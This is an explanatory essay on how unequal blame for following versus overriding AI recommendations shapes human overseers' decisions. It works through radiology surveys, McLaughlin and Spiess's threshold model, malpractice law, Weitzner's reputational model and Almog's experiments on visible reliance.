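# Blame for Following and for Overriding an AI Assistant: How Unequal Penalties Affect Decisions and Human Oversight

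## The four outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and how blame can differ between them

In many hospitals, courts and offices, software now recommends a decision and a person makes it. That person can make a mistake by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and whoever judges the mistake (a jury, an employer, a patient's family) may punish one error more than the other. The person can anticipate this, and it may affect their decision.

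A radiologist may check a head CT, a cross-sectional X-ray scan, for bleeding inside the skull after an AI has marked any bleeding it detected. The radiologist is still responsible for the final report. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with such a tool. Twenty-one agreed that they feel legally vulnerable if they override an AI recommendation, and only two agreed that they trust the tool when it conflicts with their first impression. So at least 19 felt legally vulnerable overriding a tool that they did not say they trusted in such conflicts.

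The radiologist here is the overseer, the person who receives an AI recommendation and makes the final decision. An overseer follows the AI by deciding as it recommends and overrides it by deciding against the recommendation. Since the AI may be right or wrong in either case, there are four outcomes.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer follows | Correct decision | Error, which the AI also made |
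| Overseer overrides | Error, made against the AI's advice | Correct decision; the overseer has caught an AI error |

How often each outcome occurs depends on the tool. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024), experienced radiologists rechecked 1,315 head scans from 44 hospitals in the United Kingdom against the output of one bleed detector. They judged the AI right on 1,230 scans and wrong on 85, though they could see its output, which may have made it look slightly more accurate. Most of the errors were false alarms, with 69 of its 165 flags being false, while it missed a bleed on only 16 of the 1,150 scans it passed as clear. A radiologist who always followed the AI would have made the same 85 errors, and overriding it could have improved the report only on those scans.

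### The penalty gap and its two parts

A missed bleed can do far more harm than a false alarm, so a fair comparison of blame has to hold the harm fixed. Suppose a patient has a bleed, the radiologist reports none, and treatment comes late. The patient's injury is the same whether the radiologist worked alone, followed an AI that also found nothing, or dismissed an AI's flag.

The penalty gap is the blame for the wrong override minus the blame for the equally harmful error made by following. The case without any AI splits this gap in two. The override penalty is the extra blame for an error made against the AI's advice, compared with the same error made with no AI present. Cover is the reduction in blame for an error that the AI also recommended, again compared with the same error made with no AI present. Hence:

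penalty gap = override penalty + cover

A team led by Michael Bernstein presented mock jurors with these three versions of a missed brain bleed. The jurors judged the radiologist most harshly when the AI had flagged the bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

The two parts can exist separately. The table below scores blame for the missed bleed from 0 to 100 in three imaginary hospitals.

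| | No AI | AI also found no bleed | AI flagged the bleed | Override penalty | Cover | Penalty gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 50 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Hospital C | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Hospitals A and B have the same gap, which gives nervous radiologists in both a reason to go along with the AI. In Hospital A, though, the AI can only make a radiologist's position worse, because it creates a new way to look negligent and excuses nothing. Staff there have a motive to keep it off their screens. In Hospital B it works more like insurance, so staff have a motive to welcome it, and perhaps to check the scans it has passed as clear a little less carefully. Some of the radiologists who answered Del Gaizo and colleagues sound like the staff of Hospital A. One wrote that the AI "could potentially 'frame'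 me", and others worried about output that appeared after they had signed the report. Such output comes too late to help anyone decide, but a lawyer could still find it in the record.

The override penalty and cover also need different remedies. Correcting an override penalty means judging the radiologist by what a careful reader would have made of the scan, and telling jurors how often the AI errs may help with that. Correcting cover means holding the radiologist to the same standard whether or not the AI agreed. A rule that reduces blame for wrong overrides to the ordinary level would change nothing in Hospital B, where they already carry ordinary blame. Nor would it help Hospital A to reject "the AI agreed with me" as an excuse, because nobody there accepts it now. Theorists also have to choose which pattern to assume. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*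 (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) assumes Hospital A's pattern, with an extra loss for errors made against the recommendation and the ordinary loss for errors made with it.

Either part can also be negative. In Hospital C, colleagues think worse of a radiologist who missed a bleed along with the AI than of one who missed it alone, maybe because they suspect the radiologist let the software do the reading. Cover and the gap are then both negative, which gives radiologists an incentive to override the AI.

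### Blame, attention and belief

People also follow or reject AI advice for reasons that have nothing to do with blame. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice with too little scrutiny, whatever the incentives. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the clinical evidence for it. In the clearest experiment it covers, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. An AI that errs on 12 of 40 cases is much worse than those in clinical use, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect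 on a normal working day. But no patient's care depended on the readings, so fear of a lawsuit is unlikely to explain the drop.

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, has the opposite effect. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) credits the term to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) and notes that most explanations of it are psychological. For instance, people may distrust forecasts they do not understand or dislike giving up control. Weitzner instead proposes that workers override good advice to look skilled. If he is right, one cannot tell from a record of bad overrides alone whether people misjudged the algorithm or were managing their reputations.

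Asking whether the person would decide differently if nobody could ever assign blame helps to separate these causes. Suppose the AI flags a bright spot as a possible bleed. If the radiologist concludes that the spot is harmless calcium but reports a possible bleed only because she could be blamed for dismissing it, the incentive changed her decision. If she would report a bleed either way because the overlay caught her eye and she never examined the spot properly, that is automation bias. If she would dismiss the flag either way because she distrusts software, whatever its record, that is algorithm aversion.

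The test should start from a radiologist who has already studied the scan, because blame also affects how hard people look. Some reasons to avoid overriding are also private. McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why an error made against a recommendation may hurt more. The first is institutional, since overrides can trigger audits or a backlash. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses from a reference point more heavily than equal gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point, a doctor may dread a miss that the AI would have prevented, even if no one else will ever learn of it. The two motives can produce the same decision, but removing blame would eliminate only the institutional one, and changing liability law would do little to reduce the private one.

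### Failing conventionally

The incentive is much older than AI. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes described a long-term investor who answers to a committee, a board or a bank and has to act in ways that most people consider eccentric and rash. If he succeeds, they only become surer that he is rash, and if he fails in the short run, they show him little mercy. Worldly wisdom, Keynes concluded, teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." When the investor goes against convention, he gets more blame for failing and less credit for being right. A radiologist might similarly worry that a correct override would earn little thanks.

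*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who copy each other for the sake of their reputations. Manager A decides whether to invest, then manager B decides. Each has a private signal, good or bad, about whether the investment will pay. Able managers get informative signals and the rest get noise, but no manager knows which kind he is. Each wants the labour market, which sees the decisions and later the results, to think him able. Able managers tend to be wrong together, because some of what makes an investment fail is unforeseeable. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describes smart managers as observing "a piece of the same truth" while the others observe unrelated noise. Disagreement therefore makes both managers look less able. A shared failure is weaker evidence of low ability, since two able managers could have been unlucky in the same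 way. So B may invest because A did, even if his own signal is bad.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that their result needed these shared errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that it generally does not. For example, suppose that 55 percent of such projects succeed and that a manager's signal is right 60 percent of the time, independently of anyone else's. A invests, which reveals a good signal, but B's signal is bad. The two signals cancel out, leaving a 55 percent chance of success. If the market takes B's choice as an honest report of his signal and rates him by whether it matched the result, he does better by investing whichever signal he has, so nobody can infer his signal from his choice. If a failure loses one and a half times what a success earns, a project with a 55 percent chance of success also loses money on average, and the owners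 would have turned it down had they seen both signals.

Much of this still applies when the AI takes A's place and the radiologist takes B's. If the AI made the same error as the radiologist, the case may have been hard, but if the radiologist erred by overriding the AI, only the radiologist appears to be at fault. How well a shared error excuses the radiologist should depend on the case. Of the 16 bleeds that the AI missed in the audit by Pettet and colleagues, the auditors described at least eight as small or tiny, so a radiologist who missed one of those could plausibly say it was hard to see. Many of the false flags came from patient movement or calcified tissue. Radiologists complain about such alarms because they can often tell they are false, so "the AI flagged it too" is probably a weaker excuse for accepting one. Ottaviani and Sørensen's correction also applies, so the pull toward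 following the AI does not depend on the AI and good radiologists being wrong about the same scans.

Other parts do not carry over. Managers A and B can share the blame because A has a reputation to lose, but an AI has no career. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that the consequences of a bad automated decision fall on the people and institutions responsible for the system. The developer or the hospital may bear some of them, but the overseer is the person closest to the decision, and the AI may give them little protection from blame. In an experiment in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a morally bad outcome when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was human. Similarly, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish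 Behavior?* (2025) reports that participants thought a decision-maker less responsible after following human advice than after following AI advice. However, they did not punish the two differently. They also punished selfish behaviour more leniently when it followed selfish advice than when the decision-maker had received no advice. So an AI may take on less of the responsibility than a human adviser would and still give its user some protection from punishment, at least for selfish choices, which differ from honest mistakes.

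B also copies only one predecessor about one project, but a single AI advises thousands of overseers at once, and if they all follow it, they all repeat its mistakes. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases. However, an auditor can count an AI's errors over thousands of decisions, whereas the market in Scharfstein and Stein's model has to judge each manager from a single decision. A and B are also the same kind of expert, and B loses nothing by agreeing with A. But an employer may wonder why it needs a worker who always agrees with the software, which is the concern behind Weitzner's model.

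These ideas have led to three views of the problem. The first is that the penalty gap is positive and harmful because it produces over-deference, meaning that overseers follow the AI even when their own information, properly weighed, favours overriding. The second is that the social penalty often falls on people who rely on AI, because reliance looks lazy or unskilled, so the gap is small or negative and good advice goes unused. The third is that a positive gap is often desirable, since many AIs are more accurate than the people who override them and most overrides make decisions worse. The disagreement is partly about which error juries, patients and employers punish more, and whether overseers change their decisions because of it. It is also about how much private information overseers have, meaning what they know about a case that the AI does not. Even if following is the better policy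 on average, it is unclear whether a person with good reason to follow will still catch the AI's errors.

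## The view that blame pushes people to follow AI too often

A positive penalty gap gives the overseer a reason to follow the AI in close cases that is unrelated to the patient or defendant. McLaughlin and Spiess model an overseer who reads her own evidence correctly, knows how much weight the AI's recommendation deserves, and wants good outcomes, but minds being wrong more when the AI had advised otherwise. She has no automation bias or aversion to algorithms, so any damage in the model comes from the penalty.

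### How a penalty moves the threshold

The overseer has to choose a risky or a safe action before she knows whether a case will turn out good or bad. For a radiologist reading a head scan, a bad case is a patient with a bleed, the risky action is to report no bleed, and the safe action is to report one. For a judge deciding on bail, the risky action is to release the defendant and the safe action is to jail them.

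Choosing the safe action in a good case (a false alarm) costs c_I. Choosing the risky action in a bad case (a missed bleed) costs c_II. Correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that the case is bad, given everything the overseer knows. On average the risky action then costs p × c_II and the safe action costs (1 − p) × c_I. The risky action is at least as good when

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

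If a missed bleed does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the radiologist should report the scan as clear only if she puts the chance of a bleed at 10 percent or less.

Now suppose that an AI recommends one of the two actions. The recommendation is evidence, so it changes p. It also changes what some errors cost. Δ_I is the added loss when she chooses the safe action against a risky recommendation and the case turns out good. Δ_II is the added loss when she chooses the risky action against a safe recommendation and the case turns out bad. A correct override costs nothing extra. The same comparison of expected losses now gives two thresholds for taking the risky action:

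If the AI recommends the risky action: p ≤ (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

If the AI recommends the safe action: p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

Suppose that wrong overrides hurt the radiologist exactly twice as much as ordinary errors, so that Δ_I = c_I and Δ_II = c_II. In the bleed example, her threshold for reporting a bleed falls from 10 percent to about 5 when the AI flags one, and rises to about 18 when the AI finds none. She will therefore report a bleed on a flagged scan when she thinks the chance is 7 percent, and pass an unflagged scan when she thinks it is 15 percent. Based on the harms alone, she should do the opposite in both cases. Fear of blame makes her less cautious whenever the AI has found nothing, although people usually expect it to make doctors more cautious.

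Δ_I and Δ_II are override penalties, but cover, which reduces the loss from following wrongly, would also push the overseer towards following. Suppose that both kinds of error carry a loss of 1. An override penalty of 2 makes the loss from a wrong override three times the loss from following wrongly. Cover of two thirds with no override penalty produces the same ratio, because it cuts the loss from following wrongly to one third. The overseer's threshold depends on this ratio, so it is identical in the two cases, although the penalty gap is 2 in one and two thirds in the other.

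### Adherence rises and decisions get worse

McLaughlin and Spiess's Proposition 1 is about adherence, or how often the overseer follows the AI's recommendations. If those recommendations stay the same, raising Δ_I never reduces the share of risky recommendations she follows, and raising Δ_II never reduces the share of safe ones. As Δ_I and Δ_II grow without limit, the probability that she overrides the AI and is wrong approaches zero.

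The reason is that a penalty gives her no new evidence, so it leaves p unchanged and only shifts the threshold in favor of the recommended action. She still follows the recommendation whenever she would have before, and she now also follows it in some cases where she would have overridden it. If the penalty is enormous, she overrides only when she is sure the recommendation is wrong.

Proposition 2 concerns welfare, which the model measures by the losses of a principal, the hospital or court system for which the overseer decides. The principal bears c_I and c_II but not the added losses. Raising the penalties never lowers the principal's expected loss and usually increases it, because the original threshold already minimized that loss given what the overseer knows.

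All of the damage comes from cases between the old threshold and the new one. For the flagged scan with a 7 percent chance of a bleed, reporting a bleed gives the hospital an average loss of 0.93, compared with 0.63 for reporting none. At 9.9 percent the two losses are almost equal, so choosing the worse option makes little difference. A small penalty does little harm because it affects only these near-ties, but a larger one also affects cases in which the overseer has good reason to think the AI is wrong.

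The second half of Proposition 2 is stronger. In some settings, a recommendation leaves the principal worse off than no recommendation would. Without a penalty, this cannot happen if the overseer understands the advice, because she can always decide as if she had never seen it. With a penalty, ignoring the AI exposes her to an extra loss. Suppose a radiologist errs on 5 percent of scans alone and works with an AI that errs on 10 percent. If she is never fully certain and the penalty is large enough, she will follow the AI every time and err on 10 percent, so the hospital would be better off without the AI.

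A given penalty matters more when the cases are hard. An overseer who can be sure of the answer runs no risk by overriding the AI, but if she has a fair chance of being wrong whatever she does, she may decide mainly by whether her answer matches the AI's.

### A worked example

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the model with two random numbers. The error rates below follow from their set-up with c_I = c_II = 1 and are not estimates for any real hospital or court.

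The overseer privately observes a number H and the AI observes a number M. The two numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The case is bad when H + M is at least 1. An overseer who sees only that H = 0.7 puts the chance of a bad case at 70 percent, because that is the chance that M is at least 0.3.

Working alone, she takes the risky action when H is at most 1/2. All possible cases can be drawn as a square with H along one side and M along the other, so that areas are probabilities. Her errors fill two right triangles, one containing the cases with H below 1/2 that turn out bad and the other containing those with H above 1/2 that turn out good. Each triangle has legs of length 1/2 and an area of 1/8, so she errs in 25 percent of cases. The AI alone recommends the risky action when M is at most 1/2, and by symmetry it also errs in 25 percent of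 cases.

Now suppose she sees the AI's recommendation but not M, and the AI recommends the risky action. She then knows that M is at most 1/2. If H is below 1/2, H + M cannot reach 1, so she knows that the AI is right. If H is above 1/2, the case is bad when M lies between 1 − H and 1/2, which has probability 2H − 1. With no penalty, she overrides when this probability exceeds 1/2, which happens when H exceeds 3/4.

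She can still err in two ways. She may follow with H between 1/2 and 3/4 in a case that turns out bad, or override with H above 3/4 in a case that turns out good. Each kind of error fills a triangle with legs of 1/4 and an area of 1/32, so the two add up to 1/16. Errors on safe recommendations, which she overrides when H is below 1/4, add another 1/16. The total error rate is 1/8, or 12.5 percent, compared with the 25 percent that she or the AI would make alone.

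If Δ_I = Δ_II = 2, a wrong override hurts her three times as much as any other error. She now overrides a risky recommendation only if the probability that the case is bad is above 3/4. This requires 2H − 1 > 3/4, or H > 7/8. The triangle of AI errors she lets through grows, with legs of 3/8 and an area of 9/128. The triangle of wrong overrides shrinks, with legs of 1/8 and an area of 1/128. Doubling the sum of these areas to include safe recommendations gives a total error rate of 20/128, or 15.6 percent.

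As the penalty grows without limit, the cutoff for H approaches 1. Wrong overrides disappear and the other triangle's legs reach 1/2, so its area is 1/8. Doubling that area gives an error rate of 25 percent, the same as the AI alone. The overseer still sees H, and H is just as informative, but it no longer affects any decision.

| Added loss for a wrong override | Overrides | AI errors corrected | Wrong overrides | Final error rate |
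| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 22.7% | 17.6% | 5.2% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 15.6% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 20.5% |
| Without limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

These figures are rounded shares of all cases. The second row shows that a mild penalty has little effect. When wrong overrides carry a 20 percent larger penalty than other errors, the error rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

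The share of overrides that are correct rises with the penalty, from 75 percent with no penalty to 87.5 percent with a penalty of 2 and 95 percent with a penalty of 8. A hospital that audited only its overrides would conclude that the penalty was working. It would miss the extra errors, which all occur when the radiologist agrees with the AI. Because these are errors the AI made and she didn't correct, they bear on whether she is still a check on it.

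In McLaughlin and Spiess's second example, unlike the first, H and M together do not settle the answer. The chance of a bad case is the average of H and M, and the overseer sees the AI's full risk score instead of a bare recommendation. Someone who used both numbers well would err in 33.3 percent of cases, against 37.5 percent for either number alone. But when M is above 1/2, the chance of a bad case is never below 25 percent, and with a penalty of 2 the overseer will take the risky action only if the chance is 25 percent or less. The same holds in reverse when M is below 1/2. She therefore never overrides, and the error rate is 37.5 percent. The same penalty removed a quarter of the gain in the first example but removes all of it here. Seeing a score instead of a recommendation does not help as long as she and others read a high score as advice to play safe. As a remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess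 propose that the AI withhold some recommendations.

### Where the added loss could come from

McLaughlin and Spiess trace the added losses to institutions and to loss aversion. Their examples of institutional causes come from medicine, hiring and the courts. A doctor whose patient is harmed may have to show that she followed accepted practice, which is harder if she went against the software. A manager can explain a failed hire more easily if every indicator was positive than if a test result had counted against the candidate. People who evaluate judges in the United States are supposed to consider the reasoning in written opinions, not how the case turned out. But they often know the outcome by then, and McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that this affects how they judge the reasoning.

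This kind of scrutiny falls more heavily on misses than on false alarms. An insurer may object to an unnecessary test, but the patient is unlikely to sue over it. If a judge jails a defendant who would have caused no trouble, nobody finds out that the detention was unnecessary. So Δ_II is probably larger than Δ_I in practice, and the pressure to follow is strongest when the AI recommends caution. In the first numerical example, setting Δ_II to 2 and leaving Δ_I at zero raises the error rate from 12.5 to 14.1 percent. False alarms become more common and misses become rarer, so an institution that hears only about misses might see the change as an improvement.

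Some institutions burden every override, right or wrong, for instance by demanding a written justification. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this moves the thresholds in the same way as an override penalty, which in the sense used here falls only on wrong overrides. If each override carries a loss of d for the overseer, she takes the risky action on a risky recommendation when p ≤ (c_I + d) / (c_I + c_II). With c_I = c_II = 1, setting d = 1/2 has the same effect as an added loss of 2 for wrong overrides. Once d reaches 1, she follows even when she is certain that the AI is wrong, because the paperwork is as bad for her as the error would be. An added loss for wrong overrides cannot do that, however large, because someone who is certain that the AI is wrong expects never to incur it.

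McLaughlin and Spiess calculate how large the added losses would be under loss aversion. The overseer compares her result with what following would have produced. If she follows, she neither gains nor loses. If she overrides correctly, her gain is the size of the error she avoided. If she overrides wrongly, her loss is the size of the error she made, multiplied by a loss-aversion factor λ. They prove that she then decides exactly as if Δ_I were (λ − 1) × c_I and Δ_II were (λ − 1) × c_II. If λ is 2, a wrong override counts twice as much as another error, and the error rate in the first example is 13.9 percent.

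On this account, the added loss grows with the harm, so a radiologist would be most reluctant to dismiss a flagged bleed. The institutional account predicts the same. McLaughlin and Spiess do not test the model, but they cite experiments in which people stayed closer to a recommendation when they saw it before forming a view than after. This result fits the model, but it could also arise because the first number people see anchors their judgement. Albright's work on bail in Kentucky comes closer to isolating the effect on judges' preferences.

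### What the result needs

The harm in Proposition 2 is the loss of the overseer's private information, so it occurs only if the overseer has some. A radiologist has some if she can tell why the AI raised a false flag. If the AI already uses everything she knows, following it is always right, and a penalty for overriding does not harm the hospital.

She must also weigh that information correctly. Suppose a stubborn overseer sees H but ignores what the recommendation reveals about M. With no penalty, she errs in 25 percent of cases, as if she worked alone. With the penalty of 2, she overrides a risky recommendation only when H exceeds 3/4 and a safe one only when H is below 1/4. The competent overseer chose these same cutoffs with no penalty, so the stubborn overseer's error rate falls to 12.5 percent. The same penalty raises the competent overseer's error rate by about three percentage points.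 Whether a penalty does harm therefore depends on which overseer the people who use these systems more closely resemble, which cannot be determined from the model.

The argument also assumes that the overseer and the principal agree about the error costs c_I and c_II. If a radiologist already over-reports bleeds because she fears lawsuits more than the hospital does, pressure to follow an AI built around the hospital's priorities might improve her decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess concede this possibility. They also treat the overseer's private information as fixed, although blame could change how hard the overseer looks for it.

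### Malpractice law as a source of the penalty

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), argue that American malpractice law could come to penalise doctors for overriding an AI without anyone planning it. A patient who sues must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done, and that this caused the injury. New technology can raise that standard. Froomkin and colleagues use the *T.J. Hooper* case as a starting point. In 1932, a federal appeals court held that a tugboat owner was negligent for not having a working radio to receive storm warnings, even though tug owners had no general custom of carrying one.

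Courts long treated doctors more leniently, letting them defend themselves by showing that they had done what their colleagues did. Many states have since moved away from this. Medical standards can also change quickly once there is enough evidence. Automated defibrillators became the standard for first responders in 1988, about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use. Froomkin and colleagues expect diagnostic AI to spread more easily than most medical inventions because a clinic can send its images to a remote system instead of installing expensive equipment.

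Once an AI is demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, a doctor who fails to consult it will risk liability. If she consults it but overrides a plausible diagnosis and the patient comes to harm, a lawsuit is likely because she has departed from what has become the standard. But if she follows a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, the patient will find it much harder to prove that she should have done otherwise. It will be, they write, "a courageous human who overrules it in any but the most obvious cases."

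This account includes both protection from blame for following the AI and a penalty for overriding it. The two reinforce each other because the ratio of the penalties for following and overriding is what matters. That protection is limited, however. Froomkin and colleagues say that a doctor who follows a diagnosis that any reasonable physician would have recognised as wrong could still be negligent, perhaps grossly so. The law would therefore leave her free to correct the AI's absurd mistakes. The pressure to follow the AI applies when she has good reason to doubt it but could not show that its error was obvious. In the model, over-deference does harm in those cases.

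The argument depends on the AI doing better alone than with a human partner. Froomkin and colleagues accept that if a doctor and an AI together do better than the AI alone, the combination should become the standard of care through the ordinary working of the law, unless it costs too much. Reviewing and sometimes overriding the AI would then be part of competent practice. A jury might still go wrong by comparing the AI with the doctor working alone. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 scans and the doctor alone on 90. If she overrides it on four scans and is right on three of them, the pair gets 97 right. The figures of 95 and 90 make any override look like a mistake because they measure accuracy across all 100 scans rather than on the four she chose to override.

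Legal protection for following an AI may also arrive later than the penalty for overriding it. Until following the AI is clearly the standard, a hospital that relied on a neural network may have little to offer in court except the system's track record, because it cannot explain how the network reached its diagnosis. Doctors can worry about overriding well before then. Some radiologists in the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues felt legally vulnerable, and their concern did not depend on a court having declared their software superior.

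Courts can also keep a standard after the evidence for it has weakened. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heart during labour would halve deaths during birth and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those hopes, but malpractice verdicts based on the technology continued, according to Froomkin and colleagues. If the same happened with a diagnostic AI, doctors could still face penalties for overriding it after it had lost its advantage, for instance because new scanners produced images unlike those in its training data.

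In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a correct override helps only the case at hand. In medicine it also leaves a record of a different diagnosis and of what happened to the patient, which developers can use to train the next system. Froomkin and colleagues worry most that if doctors nearly always follow the AI, these records will come to consist mostly of the AI's own diagnoses and the treatments based on them, and an error it makes consistently may go unnoticed because nobody tried anything else. They therefore want the law to require meaningful participation by a physician even when the AI is better on average. However, wrong overrides would add nothing useful to the training data, and as the AI improves there will be fewer errors for a doctor to catch.

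## The view that the social penalty falls on those who rely on AI

A doctor who follows the AI may be safe in court but still lose the respect of colleagues, who may wonder how much of the diagnosis was hers. Some economists and psychologists think the fear of losing respect keeps people from using good advice.

### Overriding to look skilled

Weitzner models a worker who has to predict one of two equally likely outcomes, such as whether a firm's cash flow will rise or fall. The worker gets a private signal, sees an algorithm's forecast and then reports his own. His manager sees both forecasts and later the outcome. Half of workers are high-skill, meaning their signals are right more often than the algorithm, and the rest are low-skill, meaning their signals are right less often. The worker knows which type he is, but the manager does not. The manager wants accurate forecasts, while the worker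 wants only to look high-skill, because his future pay depends on it.

If accuracy were all that mattered, high-skill workers would report their own signals and low-skill workers would copy the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this arrangement cannot last. If only high-skill workers overrode the algorithm, any override, even a wrong one, would show that a worker was high-skill, so low-skill workers would want to override it too.

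If low-skill workers instead always reported their own signals, the manager could judge workers only by their accuracy. A low-skill worker would then look better if he copied the algorithm, which is right more often than he is. In the stable outcome, a low-skill worker whose signal disagrees with the algorithm sometimes follows the algorithm and sometimes overrides it, at a rate that makes the two choices equally good for his reputation.

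For example, if low-skill workers' signals are right 60 percent of the time, the algorithm 80 percent and high-skill workers' signals 90 percent, Weitzner's equations imply that low-skill workers override the algorithm in about 55 percent of disagreements. The table shows the share of each type who follow or override the algorithm when it was right and when it was wrong, and what the manager concludes.

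| | High-skill workers | Low-skill workers | Manager's belief that the worker is high-skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm right, worker follows | 90% | 78% | 54% |
| Algorithm right, worker overrides | 10% | 22% | 31% |
| Algorithm wrong, worker follows | 10% | 67% | 13% |
| Algorithm wrong, worker overrides | 90% | 33% | 73% |

A low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm has only a 27 percent chance of being right. If he overrides it, he will probably be wrong and end up at 31 percent, but he could be right and reach 73 percent. If he follows it, he will probably end up at 54 percent but could fall to 13 percent. Both choices average about 43 percent.

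Wrongly following the algorithm damages the worker's reputation most, because a high-skill worker would have caught its error nine times out of ten. A wrong forecast made without an algorithm would leave the manager's belief that the worker is high-skill at 20 percent. Compared with that error, wrongly overriding the algorithm does less damage and wrongly following it does more. If blame is the damage to the worker's reputation, the override penalty is −11 points and cover is −7, for a penalty gap of −18.

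This makes the firm's decisions less accurate. Low-skill workers are right 69 percent of the time, but would be right 80 percent of the time if they copied the algorithm. Accuracy across both types is 79.5 percent, slightly below the algorithm's 80 and well below the 85 that the firm would get if everyone used the algorithm efficiently. In Weitzner's own example, the three accuracies are much closer together, at 55, 60 and 62 percent. Low-skill workers there almost never follow the algorithm when they disagree with it, and average accuracy is 58.5 percent, compared with 60 for the algorithm alone.

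Weitzner also finds that low-skill workers override the algorithm more when it is less accurate, even if it is still more accurate than they are. They do so because their overrides are then less likely to be wrong, and because high-skill workers disagree with a weaker algorithm more often, which makes overriding it look more like a sign of skill.

Scharfstein and Stein's managers also care only about their reputations, but they copy each other. The difference is largely that those managers don't know how able they are, so their willingness to disagree reveals nothing about their ability. Weitzner's workers do know how able they are, so disagreement is a sign of confidence. Real overseers are probably somewhere in between. A radiologist with twenty years of feedback on her reports has a better idea of how she compares with the AI than a trainee does.

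The model leaves out some things that matter in hospitals and courts, such as lawsuits over wrong overrides. In the model, a worker who wrongly overrides the algorithm loses only the manager's good opinion. Weitzner adds that the model applies only when decisions are not too frequent, since a manager who saw hundreds of outcomes would soon know how good each worker was. Some workers must also be better than the algorithm, which will be true in fewer jobs as algorithms improve.

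### Experiments on visible reliance

If Weitzner is right, people should rely on AI less when others can see it. David Almog, an economist at Northwestern University, tested this twice with the same task. Participants sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, they chose an answer, then saw an AI's answer, and could switch to it if the two differed. Almog told them, correctly, that the AI was right 85 percent of the time. He measured reliance as the share of images on which they switched.

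Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, recruited 220 Americans online and offered them a chance at a $5 bonus that depended only on accuracy. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won. Half of them knew in advance that the caller, a stranger with no influence over their pay, would also review how often they had switched and compare it with the average. The other group switched on 44 percent of images, and the group expecting the review switched on 4.5 percentage points fewer. The reviewed group's final accuracy was 78.2 percent, compared with 80.9 percent in the other group, a loss of about six correct answers for every ten fewer switches. Before the call, 42 people in the reviewed group said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 in the other group.

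In the second experiment, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour platform, for $10 each. He told them that 30 percent would get a second job at double the pay, and that a human-resources specialist's scores would guide the choice. In one group, the specialist saw only each worker's final accuracy. In the other two, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer.

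| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The small difference in accuracy before seeing the AI's answer could easily be chance. The drops in reliance and final accuracy were clear, even though Almog had told the workers that the specialist would score them only on how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI. Relying on the AI made them more accurate, so they had no good reason to be seen relying on it less, unless they expected the specialist to hold it against them anyway.

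In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a small penalty changes only close decisions, but Almog's workers also held back from relying on the AI in decisions that were not close. In a simulation, Almog randomly cancelled 14 percent of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. Their average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the gain of workers whose reliance was visible. The switches that workers gave up to avoid looking reliant on AI were therefore about as valuable as the ones they made.

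It is less clear that the workers were trying to signal skill in Weitzner's sense. None of them was more accurate alone than the AI, so by his definition none was high-skill, though some may have thought they were. Almog also told one of the two visible groups that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform. This should have left them with less to prove, but they avoided the AI as much as the other visible group did. Some later said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

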